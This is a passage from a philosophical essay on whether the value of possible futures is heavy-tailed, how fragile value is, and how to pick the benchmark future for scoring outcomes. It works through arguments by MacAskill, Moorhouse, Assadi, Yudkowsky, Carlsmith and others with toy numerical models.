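The answers are also uncertain. Someone who only means that one experience was clearly better may write "twice as good" because it is a round number. Most people also gave higher ratios than their own ratings implied, 88% of them for pleasure and 86% for pain. Ratings of 10 and 8, for example, imply a ratio of 1.25. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people give very different experiences similar ratings near the top of the scale. People may also exaggerate when asked for a multiple. The researchers present the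 study as a pilot and recommend a larger survey that checks for exaggeration and difficulty with numbers.

Even if the answers are accurate, they support only a modest claim. Despite its name, the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis is only that the most intense human experiences are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that they aren't too rare to matter. Extremity of the best requires a factor of 1,000, measured against the average of ordinary uses, which may be well above the mildest experience. The survey also provides no direct evidence about minds unlike ours.

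### Reasons to expect smaller differences

Experiments on perception, however, suggest that value may not be heavy-tailed. Weber–Fechner laws, which roughly describe how people perceive light, sound and weight, say that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If a stimulus of 10 units produces a sensation of 1, then 100 units produce 2 and 1,000 produce 3. A logarithm can remove a heavy tail altogether. If the stimuli follow a Pareto distribution, the sensations follow an exponential one, in which very high values are extremely rare. MacAskill and Assadi cite some evidence that pleasant feelings follow a similar rule.

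They also explain how such a rule could allow large differences. Pleasure could level off within each kind of experience but vary enormously between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but holding a baby may still be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream. This pattern would fit the claims of Russell and Dostoevsky, who compared love and epileptic ecstasy, respectively, with the rest of life.

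People's choices are harder to reconcile with huge differences. In informal polls, MacAskill and Assadi found that people generally refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. A wish not to die could explain this, so they suggest two other choices in which nobody dies. In each, one option is ten years that are always as good as the best experiences of your life so far. The alternatives are:

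- a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neutral overall;
- three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years.

If the best possible experience were far more than a thousand times as good as the best of your life, both alternatives should look better than the guarantee. MacAskill and Assadi find that the guarantee seems better, or at least that the answer is unclear. The second alternative involves no risk, so caution about gambling can't explain why someone turns it down. A failure of imagination might explain it, since nobody has had the best possible experience.

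These choices also compare the best possible experience with the peaks of a human life, whereas the thousandfold test compares the best uses with ordinary ones. If the best possible experience were 100 times as good as a human peak, and a human peak were 50 times as good as the average ordinary use, the best possible experience would be 5,000 times as good as the average ordinary use. So someone could prefer the guarantee in both cases and still accept extremity of the best.

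People also disagree about whether pleasure can far exceed what humans feel. MacAskill and Assadi share Shulman's view that evolution made extreme pain easier to produce than extreme joy, and suggest other beings could feel joy as intense as human misery can be. Knutsson (2017), in *Reply to Shulman's "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?"*, criticizes other parts of Shulman's argument but doesn't dispute that beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans can.

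In a later paper, however, Knutsson defends the idea that no experience is better than one completely free of disturbances such as aches, boredom, loneliness and regret. He tries to show that this idea is hard to refute, not to prove it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that if people are mainly driven to satisfy needs and desires, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. The Greek philosopher Epicurus similarly held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. Such views would limit how good a moment can be for one mind, but they would not make all uses of resources equally efficient. A computer that ran a million contented minds could still produce far more value than one that used the same energy to run a single contented mind.

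MacAskill and Assadi argue that if the value of experiences adds up, and experiences depend on computation, then physical limits on computation per unit of resources also limit value. Those limits seem very far away. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports on research in which scientists argued that artificial computing could become more than 10⁷ times as efficient as it is today. They also estimated that living things, when they copy the information in DNA, are about 10 times as efficient as today's computers. On these figures, future computers could be more than a million times as efficient as life on Earth.

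That easily allows for a thousandfold gap between the best future and the present. But an advanced civilization would probably want efficient computers whatever it used them for. If so, most futures in which civilization survives would share this advantage, and the gap between them would depend on what each civilization chose to compute.

### Two verdicts on the same evidence

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in August 2025 that the value of likely uses of resources is probably so heavy-tailed that even a universe full of free and happy beings would fall far short of being mostly great. They relied on the same testimony and survey, and on analogies with wealth, consumer goods and global health programmes. In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi recommended agnosticism about extremity of the best. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, they say the claim isn't obviously wrong but they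 "wouldn't bet on it". A commenter on the summary disagreed, and thought it very likely that the best use of resources is far better than most others.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern gaps of different sizes. On a linear view, if every future uses all the available resources and the best use is three times as efficient as a typical one, a typical future scores about 0.33. That is below the 0.5 threshold for being mostly great, but the gap is far smaller than a thousandfold. Someone can therefore consistently think that most futures would miss the threshold and doubt that they would score close to 0.

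The evidence gives little support for a precise number in either case. Nearly all of it is about pleasure and pain, and MacAskill and Assadi find other theories of well-being even harder to assess. Suppose well-being consists in getting what you want, and someone creates a being that wants a wonderful life far more than it wants an ordinary good one. We can't tell from its preferences alone whether it would gain enormously more than a human from the wonderful life or less than a human from the ordinary one. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is just as unclear how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

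### Can uncertainty create a heavy tail?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that someone who is merely unsure whether the distribution of value is heavy-tailed should use an expected distribution that is heavy-tailed. For example, suppose you give equal probability to two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that a use is more than *x* times as good as a typical one falls exponentially, and is practically zero by the time *x* reaches 1,000. On the second, the chance is 1/*x*, so it is 1 in 1,000 at that point. Your overall chance is the average of the two, which is about 1 in 2,000 when *x* is 1,000 and 1 in 20,000 when *x* is 10,000, so the tail is half as high as on the second hypothesis but falls no faster.

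They credit this point to the economist Martin Weitzman, who studied climate catastrophes. Weitzman argued that predictions about rare, extreme events inherently tend to be heavy-tailed, because we cannot learn how likely the extremes are from limited data. A standard result in statistics shows why. If you know the spread of a bell curve, your prediction for the next measurement has thin tails. But if you have to estimate the spread from five measurements, and start with no firm views about it, your prediction has a power-law tail with an index of 4. We have no measurements of how an advanced civilization uses its resources.

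Even climate economists disagree about how far to trust such tails. In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier argues that Weitzman and his fellow economist William Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about how economists should do their work. The tail also depends on what someone assumes before seeing any data. A person who is certain that efficiency has a low physical limit will not assign a heavy tail above that limit, however uncertain they are about everything below it.

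Uncertainty about the tail also affects scores less than expected multiples. Suppose the best use of resources is equally likely to be 1.25 times or 1,250 times as good as a typical one. The expected multiple is about 626, and nearly all of it comes from the second possibility. But if every future uses all the available resources, a typical future scores 0.8 in the first case and 0.0008 in the second, so its average score is about 0.4, and it still has an even chance of being mostly great. A heavy-tailed expected distribution therefore shows that the best futures *might* be vastly better than the rest, but not that this is likely.

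MacAskill and Assadi raise a further problem for attempts to argue from moral uncertainty that the best futures are far better than the rest. Someone might think a tenfold gap more likely than a thousandfold one, but let the thousandfold view dominate their expectations because it puts so much more at stake. By the same reasoning, a view with a gap of a hundred thousand should dominate the thousandfold view unless it is at least a hundred times less likely, and a view with a gap of ten billion should dominate in turn. Unless the probabilities fall fast enough to stop this, which would be hard to justify, the expected value of the best use has no finite limit. They take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extreme views.

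### When people divide the resources

Even if the best use of resources were a thousand times as efficient as the others, a future could still get an intermediate score, because different groups might settle different galaxies and use them differently. On a linear view, if people turned 30% of all resources into valorium and used the rest a thousandth as efficiently, the future would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 0.30. MacAskill and Assadi use this possibility to argue against the idea that almost all futures are either nearly worthless or nearly perfect.

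Trade could raise the score further. Suppose some people want to protect living planets, and others want to fill as many galaxies as possible with hedonium. The first group could take the few star systems with habitable planets, and the second could take distant galaxies that few others want and that would take a very long time to reach. Both groups might get most of what they value, even if each thought the other's use of resources was almost worthless.

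## Can one flaw cost most of a future's value?

A future could use every reachable galaxy and still be almost worthless if it lacked one thing that matters. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals).

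Yudkowsky doesn't mean that the future has to look human. He would welcome a galactic civilization of strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine. But he thinks human values would have to guide the process that led there, and he imagines what might happen if a powerful mind had nearly all of those values but lacked one:

- A mind without boredom might find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time.
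- A mind that wanted pleasant feelings, but didn't care whether they matched reality, might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
- A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible.

Yudkowsky then argues that the missing value would not come back by itself. In his view, intelligence alone would not lead a mind to find endless repetition pointless. The human desire for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution, and a mind that lacks this desire has no reason to want it. He also argues that a mind can succeed without boredom, because exploring is useful only until the mind has found a good enough option, which it can then repeat over and over. He concludes that valuable things appear only when something that values them acts to create them.

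Unlike this reasoning about goals, the claim that almost all value would be lost depends on the examples. Someone who thinks only happiness matters could regard a single blissful experience, repeated across the universe, as close to the best possible future.

### Leaving a value out and getting it slightly wrong

Yudkowsky writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one of them could. Many readers take away a broader lesson, which Carlsmith (2024) summarizes in *An even deeper atheism*. It is that extreme optimization for slightly wrong goals tends to produce worthless or horrible results. Yudkowsky sometimes encourages this reading. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took up 1,000 bytes, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly as someone began to alter it.

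A toy example shows why the two claims differ. Suppose a society divides its resources between happiness and novelty, and the result has a value of 2 × √(*h* × *n*), where *h* and *n* are the two shares. An even split is best and has a value of 1. A planner who forgets about novelty spends everything on happiness, for a value of 0. A planner who cares about both but gives happiness 60% of the weight splits the resources 60 to 40, for a value of about 0.98. Even a 90 to 10 split has a value of 0.6.

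The researcher Katja Grace raised a similar objection in 2019. She pointed out that the usual examples leave out a value entirely, which is like describing a face without mentioning nostrils. A machine learning system trained on many faces also learns them imperfectly, but most of what it produces still looks very much like a face. Values learned from examples might be imperfect in the same harmless way. She also doubted that the errors would be permanent. If no AI system suddenly takes over the world, people can keep correcting mistakes, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than AI gains influence.

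However, an error about what happiness *is* could be much worse than an error about how much it matters. If a planner's definition also fits a simple circuit that feels nothing, and the circuit takes fewer resources to build than a happy mind, the planner may fill the universe with circuits. The blog post *On the fragility of values* argues that the fragility lies in defining values, and that values are reasonably robust once someone has fully spelled them out. Suppose that U measures true value and is 100 in the best future, but an agent maximizes U + W, where W is an irrelevant quantity between 0 and 1. The agent will never give up more than 1 unit of U, because W can't make up for a larger loss, so it will achieve at least 99. But a definition that is wrong by only a few words can lose almost all 100 units.

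Grace also suggested that slightly wrong values might still lead to a wondrous utopia, though not the best one that people could have designed with thousands of years of thought. If she is right, such a future could be very good and still score low as a fraction of the best attainable one. On a linear view, a utopia that used its resources a tenth as efficiently as possible would score at most 0.1.

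### Why the tails come apart

Small errors are most worrying when someone pursues a goal to an extreme, because traits that go together in ordinary cases often diverge at the extremes. Lewis (2015) observes in *Why the tails come apart* that the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are very good, but not the best of their time.

Lewis explains this with a model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, two independent traits that each follow a bell curve. Suppose that 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are three above. The most conscientious of the 10 will probably be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on that trait, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3.0 above. Adding the two traits gives about 5.5 for the richest person in the smaller group and 6.0 for the richest in the larger one. The richest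 person overall is therefore probably in the larger group, even though the smaller, smarter group is richer on average.

By itself, this effect is mild. Suppose an agent can choose among a million options, and the score it uses has a correlation of 0.9 with their true value. If both follow bell curves, the option with the highest score will on average be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean in true value, and the best option about 4.9. The agent therefore gets 90% of the possible improvement over the mean.

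The loss is severe only if value rises steeply at the extremes. If each standard deviation makes an option ten times as valuable, the same gap typically makes the agent's choice about a third as good as the best option. With a correlation of 0.5, it is typically about 1/270 as good. So the separation of the tails can greatly increase the loss when value is heavy-tailed, but it is not evidence that value is heavy-tailed.

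Carlsmith describes a stronger argument called "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable when people aim at it. Two sets of values may be correlated across familiar options, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, where the correlation may disappear. The best option according to one set would then be no better than a random one according to the other, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless. Carlsmith doesn't consider this airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation would disappear.

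### Are other people's values worthless to us?

The extremal Goodhart argument can apply to people as well as machines. Carlsmith says that some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experiences forever, or one in which people had those experiences inside a simulation. By the standards of *Value is Fragile*, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they brought about such a future.

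Other people who seem to agree could also end up wanting very different futures. Classical utilitarians care about both happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They have a lot in common today, but Carlsmith notes that the ideal universe is full of bliss for the first group and empty for the second. He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that moral systems agree about theft and charity because people built them to fit the same everyday cases. Taken to extremes, a religious morality might have everyone sing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, which a utilitarian would consider a waste of resources.

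If every small difference in values were ruinous, you couldn't trust anyone else with the future. You couldn't even trust yourself next year, because reading a book or falling in love might change yours slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

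Someone who rejects the conclusion has to explain which premise fails for humans. Perhaps people would come to share nearly the same values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Or perhaps people's selfish and local desires would eventually be satisfied, leaving their more impartial values to decide what happens to the rest of the universe. He asks why an AI's values couldn't be satisfied in the same way. If differences in values between humans turn out not to be ruinous, that is some evidence that small differences are less dangerous in general, including those between humans and AI systems.

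### Value as a product

MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay gives many examples of subtler flaws, which could spoil even common-sense utopia without making anyone in it unhappy. People might own digital minds as they own software today, or might give them the vote and soon be outnumbered. They might build machines that feel only bliss when friendship and knowledge matter too, or build machines that also have friendships and knowledge when only bliss matters. A broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs.

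They argue that severe flaws like these have been normal throughout history. Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other serious wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong.

One flaw could remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a future has six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because the third factor is so low. The product of the other five is about 0.71.

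In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, the future's value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value of each factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected value of the future is 2^−N, because the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values. That is 0.25 with two factors, about 0.03 with five and about 0.001 with ten.

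MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with a person's life. Someone with good relationships, work and finances but severe depression or chronic pain might have a level of well-being closer to that of a typical person than to that of the happiest people alive. This supports the idea that one serious problem can undo a lot of good. But it doesn't suggest a loss as large as the 97% that a single factor removes in the six-factor example, because a typical life is worth far more than 3% of an excellent one.

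### How much do the assumptions matter?

The factors may not be independent. If all six always had the same value, the expected product would be 1/7, or about 0.14, which is about nine times the 0.016 for six independent factors. A society that listened to moral arguments might treat animals, digital minds and future generations well for the same reason. The essay *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* describes a similar pattern in people's careers. Arnold Schwarzenegger was a champion bodybuilder, a film star and a governor, which would be very unlikely if success in each field were independent. Bodybuilding made him famous enough to get film roles, and his film career helped him enter politics.

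Factors can also conflict. If more freedom always meant less protection from suffering, those two factors might always add up to 1. Their expected product would then be about 0.17, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

The number of factors is also partly arbitrary. If someone splits the factor "well-being" into intensity and duration, and again assumes each is uniform, the expected value of the future halves, although nothing about the future has changed. To avoid this, the two new factors would each need to average about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A long list of possible flaws can therefore make the future look worse than it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list also draws on many moral views, and few people would accept all of it. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter would not count a lack of friendship as a flaw in itself.

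The largest assumption is that the factors multiply. The table compares the product with three other rules. The square-root rule averages the square roots of the factors and squares the result, so a high factor partly makes up for a low one. The geometric mean of six factors is the sixth root of their product.

| Rule for combining six factors | Score of the example | One factor at 0, the others at 1 | Expected score if factors are independent and uniform |
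|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Square-root rule | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.53 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.021 | 0 | 0.016 |

The same future is either mostly great or nearly worthless, depending on whether we add or multiply the values of its goods. Adding suits goods that are valuable separately, such as the lives on two distant planets, while multiplying suits goods that matter only in combination. For example, a population's total happiness is its size multiplied by its average happiness, so a vast population of beings that feel nothing has no happiness.

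The last two rows of the table show that multiplication alone doesn't guarantee low scores. The product and the geometric mean rank futures in the same order, and both fall to 0 if any factor does. They differ only in how they rank gambles. As the number of factors grows, the expected product shrinks towards 0, but the expected geometric mean never falls below about 0.37. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore need to show both that one flaw can spoil the other goods and that the raw product is the right measure of value under risk.

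In the model, every factor can also come arbitrarily close to 0. If each of the six factors ranged from 0.5 to 1 instead, the expected product would be 0.18, and no single flaw could remove more than half of the value. The worst possible future would score 0.016, the same as the expected score in the original model.

The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it has no futures worse than extinction. It would make more sense to let only one factor, such as average well-being, be negative, so that a larger population would make a miserable future worse. If every factor could be negative, two failures of −0.5 would multiply to give +0.25.

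### Fragility, rarity and unity

Moorhouse distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. Fragility is how much value tends to change when a future changes slightly. Rarity is how small a share of possible futures are more than half as good as the best. Unity is whether the best futures resemble each other or are far apart, with worthless or bad ones in between.

Value can be fragile without being rare. Suppose the possible futures are numbered, and the even ones are perfect while the odd ones are worthless. One step from a perfect future destroys all its value, but half of all futures are perfect. Value can also be rare without being fragile, like a single gentle hill on an enormous plain. A step in any direction from near the top loses little height, but hardly any of the land is high. Unity matters most for compromise, because if the best futures are far apart, a future halfway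 between two of them may be worthless.

The best futures in the product model are close together and rare. With six factors, only about 1 in 12,000 futures has a product above 0.5, though more would count as mostly great if the benchmark were an excellent future instead of a perfect one. But the best futures aren't fragile in Moorhouse's sense, because lowering a factor from 1 to 0.99 reduces the value by only 1%. The model therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that the near-total loss of one value can be ruinous, but not the claim that any small error is ruinous. Small errors become serious only if there are many, as with a hundred factors at 0.99, whose product is about 0.37.

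Fragility doesn't imply a heavy tail either. In the example with odd and even futures, value is as fragile as possible, but a perfect future is only twice as good as the average one. The product model can't have a heavy upper tail in the strict sense, because no product exceeds 1. But with ten factors, a perfect future is still 1,024 times as good as the average one.

It also doesn't follow that success is unlikely. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a mostly-great future to a small island, which a ship with good navigation might reach anyway. The low averages in their model come from drawing each factor at random. If people's efforts raised the average of all six independent factors to 0.9, the expected product would be 0.53. But they would have to improve nearly all the factors. Perfecting only one doubles the expected product, a large gain with three factors but a negligible one with a hundred.

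A flaw is easier to fix if people can tell that something is wrong. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, anyone can open the lock in at most 60 tries, but if nothing happens until all six are right, it could take a million. Some moral failures are like dials that click, because people who are hungry or in pain usually complain, and others can respond. Other failures may go unnoticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that future people could engineer their own preferences, or those of their children, until they were satisfied with mediocre lives. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is an extreme case, because it would never feel that anything was missing, however long it repeated itself.

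## What should count as the best, if values are heavy-tailed?

Every score depends on what gets the value 1. Three natural candidates are the best future that could happen, a future at a high percentile, such as the 99.99th percentile that MacAskill and Moorhouse chose, and the average value of all futures above such a percentile. If value is heavy-tailed, these benchmarks can differ by many orders of magnitude, whereas the choice would hardly matter if the best futures were only slightly better than ordinary ones.

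Extinction scores 0 on every benchmark, so switching benchmarks multiplies every score by the same number. The ranking of futures and the ratios between their scores stay the same, but the distance from each future to the best changes, as does the share of futures that count as mostly great.

### The best possible future

The obvious reading of "the best" is the true maximum, and people who use the measure sometimes talk as if they mean that. In an April 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a near-best future as at least 90% as good as "a future that we could have". There probably is a maximum, at least for views that can compare all futures. MacAskill and Assadi point out in their Forethought paper that current physical theories seem to allow only a finite number of arrangements of the matter and energy within humanity's reach, and one of those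 must be at least as good as all the others.

But the maximum does not depend on how likely the best outcome was. Suppose historians a hundred years from now judge their world to be half as good as the best that could have happened, so it scores 50%. They then discover that an outcome five times as good as the old maximum had also been possible, with a probability of 10^−1,000,000, which is about the chance of tossing 3.3 million heads in a row. Their world's score falls to 10%.

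The discovery makes nothing in that world worse, and it barely changes the expected value of the future. If the old maximum is worth 1, the new outcome adds only 5 × 10^−1,000,000. The fall to 10% depends on the new outcome being worth five times the old maximum, and it would be just as large if that outcome were a billion times less likely.

50% and 10% are both correct because they are answers to different questions. But a fivefold fall in a score ought to be important news. With the maximum as the benchmark, it could mean that the world is five times worse than people had thought, or only that somebody has thought of a much better but very unlikely future.

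MacAskill and Assadi's thousandfold test has the same weakness. Its top group contains only uses of resources at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in the whole distribution, however unlikely that use is. Suppose the best uses are only 10 times as efficient as ordinary ones, so the distribution fails the test. If there is also a 10^−1,000,000 chance that someone finds a use 1,000 times as efficient as the old best, the top group contains only that use. The average of the ordinary uses barely changes, so the distribution now passes. Comparing with the maximum therefore brings back the merely possible uses that they wanted to exclude.

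### What a percentile fixes

Using a percentile as the benchmark almost completely removes the problem. A new outcome with a probability of 10^−1,000,000 makes up only 10^−999,996 of the best 1 in 10,000 futures, so in a smooth distribution it moves the benchmark by a similarly tiny proportion, and the historians' score barely changes.

A percentile also requires only a ranking. To find the future at the 99.99th percentile, people have to agree on which futures are better, but not on how much better. Two people could disagree about whether value grows in proportion to welfare or levels off and still choose the same benchmark, though they would give different scores to the futures below it.

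However, a percentile can be unstable in a different way if the distribution has a gap. Suppose that ordinary futures are spread evenly in value from 0 to 10, with a small chance of a splendid future worth 1,000. If that chance is 0.009%, the future at the 99.99th percentile is an ordinary one worth almost 10, and about half of all futures are mostly great. If the chance is 0.011%, the benchmark is 1,000 and only the splendid futures are mostly great. Raising the probability by 1 in 50,000 adds about 0.02 to the expected value of the future, but it cuts every score to about a hundredth of what it was.

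### Whose probabilities?

Finding a percentile requires a probability distribution over futures, and there is more than one option. MacAskill and Trammell refer to "your probability distribution over value", while MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, use a well-informed distribution. These distributions can produce very different benchmarks.

Suppose you are 99% sure that possible futures range evenly in value from 0 to 10, but think there is a 1% chance that they range evenly from 0 to 1,000. The 99.99th percentile of your combined distribution is 990, because the best 1 in 10,000 futures come from the second hypothesis. A future worth 5 therefore scores about 0.005. If you gave the second hypothesis only a 0.1% chance, the benchmark would still be 900. The benchmark depends almost entirely on whichever hypothesis allows the most valuable futures, as long as its probability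 is well above 1 in 10,000.

MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this with what they call a "pseudo-objective" distribution, an idea they took from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2022). To say how likely an institution was to last for a very long time, those three researchers imagined an observer who had seen the histories of millions of civilisations like ours. The observer would know far more than we do about where each path tends to lead, but would still treat the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Small differences grow quickly in chaotic systems, so even enormous knowledge and computing power would improve such predictions only up to a point.

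Millions of civilisations is about the right number for estimating a benchmark set at the 99.99th percentile of value. Among a million, about 100 would lie above that percentile, which would be enough to estimate the benchmark to within about 10% if value followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1. With only 10,000 civilisations, the estimate would depend on one or two of them.

In the example with two hypotheses, this observer would know which one was true, so the benchmark would be either 10 or 1,000. You could then give a future worth 5 a 99% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 1% chance of scoring 0.005. This seems a more natural way to describe your uncertainty than a single score of 0.005.

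The drawback is that you no longer know how much value a given score represents. A tenth of the benchmark is worth 1 on the first hypothesis and 100 on the second. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely, and an action would raise the score by 0.1 if the first is true and lower it by 0.05 if the second is true. The action raises the expected score by 0.025 but lowers the expected value by 24.5. Expected scores only rank actions correctly if the same benchmark applies whichever hypothesis is true. You can get such a benchmark from your own distribution, but a hypothesis that allows very large values can dominate it.

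One of MacAskill and Trammell's arguments depends on this choice. They note that nobody knows the most that a given amount of computation could achieve. If the limit is very high, a takeover by AI systems is more likely, but a good civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. Someone who prevents a takeover is therefore more likely to be in a world with a high limit, so MacAskill and Trammell reason that the future this person saves should score higher on average. That follows if the same benchmark applies to worlds with high and low limits. If each world has its own well-informed benchmark, a higher limit raises both the benchmark and the value of the futures measured against it, so the average score may not rise.

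Greaves had to make a similar choice when she defined an existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value. She compares a person's own degrees of belief, the probabilities that the evidence supports, and objective chances. The first two change as people learn more and differ between people, so a benchmark based on them would too.

Objective chances are more stable, but the chances in fundamental physics would make a useless benchmark. Greaves points out that if physics is deterministic, the actual future always has a probability of 1. It would then be at every percentile, including the 99.99th, so any future better than extinction would score 1 if it happened. She suggests using the chances in higher-level theories instead. President Kennedy was talking about chances of this kind when he put the risk of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of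 three and even".

The pseudo-objective distribution shares a difficulty that Greaves raises for higher-level chances, because the imaginary observer also ignores the finest details. Biology, psychology and social science describe the world at different levels, and it is hard to say which should settle the probabilities. An observer who could predict individual people's choices would consider fewer futures possible than one who could predict only large social trends, and might choose a different benchmark.

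### Which futures belong in the distribution?

Another choice is how much detail to include in a "future". *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* discusses this for bad futures and notes that the same analysis works for good ones. If each outcome is a complete history of everything, the distribution may be very unequal just because we don't know how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. The essay suggests instead using possible states of the world at some later time, and assigning each the suffering we would expect to follow from it, given our uncertainty about those questions.

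The benchmark could change enormously depending on whether the distribution covers complete histories or states of civilisation. Suppose a civilisation makes the best possible use of its resources. It would create 1 unit of value in a small universe and a million in a large one, and the two are equally likely. If the distribution covers complete histories, the benchmark is a million, and the civilisation scores one millionth if the universe turns out to be small. If it covers states of civilisation, this state has an expected value of about 500,000, which is also the benchmark as long as such states aren't too rare. The civilisation then scores 1 whatever the size of the universe.

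The benchmark must also specify the date from which futures count as attainable. Suppose futures worth up to 1,000 are possible until a dictatorship takes permanent control, and nothing above 10 is possible afterwards. A future worth 9 scores 0.009 against a benchmark set before the takeover and 0.9 against one set after it. Anyone using the later benchmark would have to call this a near-best future.

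Improvements can fail to raise the score in the same way. If some reform made every possible future twice as good, the benchmark would double too, and no score would rise. To compare actions, one therefore has to choose the distribution first and keep the benchmark fixed while evaluating each action.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use two distributions. They take the benchmark from all futures, including those in which people work hard to bring about the best outcomes. When they judge how rare mostly-great futures are, they leave out that effort and assume only that humanity survives. Their "no easy eutopia" thesis is therefore not true by definition, because futures without that effort could all be close to the benchmark.

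But the thesis can then depend on how likely serious effort is to succeed. In the example with ordinary futures worth up to 10 and splendid ones worth 1,000, suppose that only serious effort leads to the splendid ones. If that effort has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, half of the ordinary futures are mostly great. If it has a greater chance, none of them are, even though the ordinary futures themselves are unchanged.

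### How the tail sets the benchmark

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't calculate how the benchmark depends on the weight of the tail, but a Pareto distribution makes it easy to do. Let the least valuable future be worth 1, so that the chance of a future worth more than *x* is *x*^−α, where α is the tail index. Write *e* for the chance of beating the benchmark, which is 0.0001 at the 99.99th percentile. The benchmark *b* then satisfies *b*^−α = *e*, so

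*b* = *e*^(−1/α).

Moving the benchmark from the 99.9th to the 99.99th percentile divides *e* by 10, which multiplies the benchmark's value by 10^(1/α) and divides every score by the same factor. That factor is about 3.2 when α = 2 and 10 when α = 1. With thinner tails the benchmark rises much less, by about a third if values follow an exponential distribution and by less than 0.1% if they are spread evenly from 0 to some maximum.

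A future is mostly great if it is worth at least *b*/2. The chance of that is (*b*/2)^−α, which simplifies to

2^α × *e*.

For a tail index α between 1 and 3, the first factor lies between 2 and 8. If the best future is set at the 99.99th percentile, between 0.02% and 0.08% of futures are mostly great. If it is set at the 90th percentile, the share is 20% for α = 1 and 40% for α = 2. So if value follows a power law, the claim that mostly-great futures are rare depends almost entirely on the choice of percentile.

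The share of futures that are mostly great is much smaller under a power law than under a distribution with a thinner tail. With the benchmark at the 99.99th percentile, the share is about 50% if values are spread evenly upward from 0, 1% if they follow an exponential distribution, and 0.04% if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2. Making a power-law tail even heavier changes the share much less. Going from α = 2 to α = 1 only halves it, to 0.02%, while the median future's score falls from 0.014 to 0.0002. The median score is therefore a much better indicator of how heavy the tail is.

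A Pareto distribution leaves out futures with zero or negative value, but the two results about the benchmark depend only on the top of the distribution. If futures worth at least half as much as the benchmark follow a power law, the share of mostly-great futures is still 2^α × *e*, however the rest are distributed. The multiplier of 10^(1/α) also holds if the power law covers everything above the 99.9th percentile.

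The table gives the results for a benchmark at the 99.99th percentile. Its last two columns concern the futures above the benchmark.

| Tail index (α) | Benchmark (*b*) | Score of the median future | Mostly-great futures | Share of expected value above the benchmark | Average above the benchmark, as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.5 | 0.06 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.014 | 0.04% | 1% | 2 |
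| 1.5 | 464 | 0.003 | 0.03% | 5% | 3 |
| 1.1 | 4,329 | 0.0004 | 0.02% | 43% | 11 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02% | undefined | infinite |

The second column shows that a benchmark would be hard to estimate. MacAskill and Assadi warn in their Forethought paper that small changes in the thickness of a tail can make extreme outliers vastly more or less likely. When α falls from 2 to 1.1, the probability of a future worth more than 1,000 rises about 500-fold, and the benchmark rises from 100 to more than 4,000.

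People who agree about most of the distribution could still disagree completely about the benchmark. In a 2022 comment on *How binary is longterm value?*, Vasco Grilo gave an example in which the median value of the future is about 10^15 and the 95th percentile about 10^42. He mentioned two distributions that could have this pattern, the lognormal and the loguniform (in which every order of magnitude within a range is equally likely).

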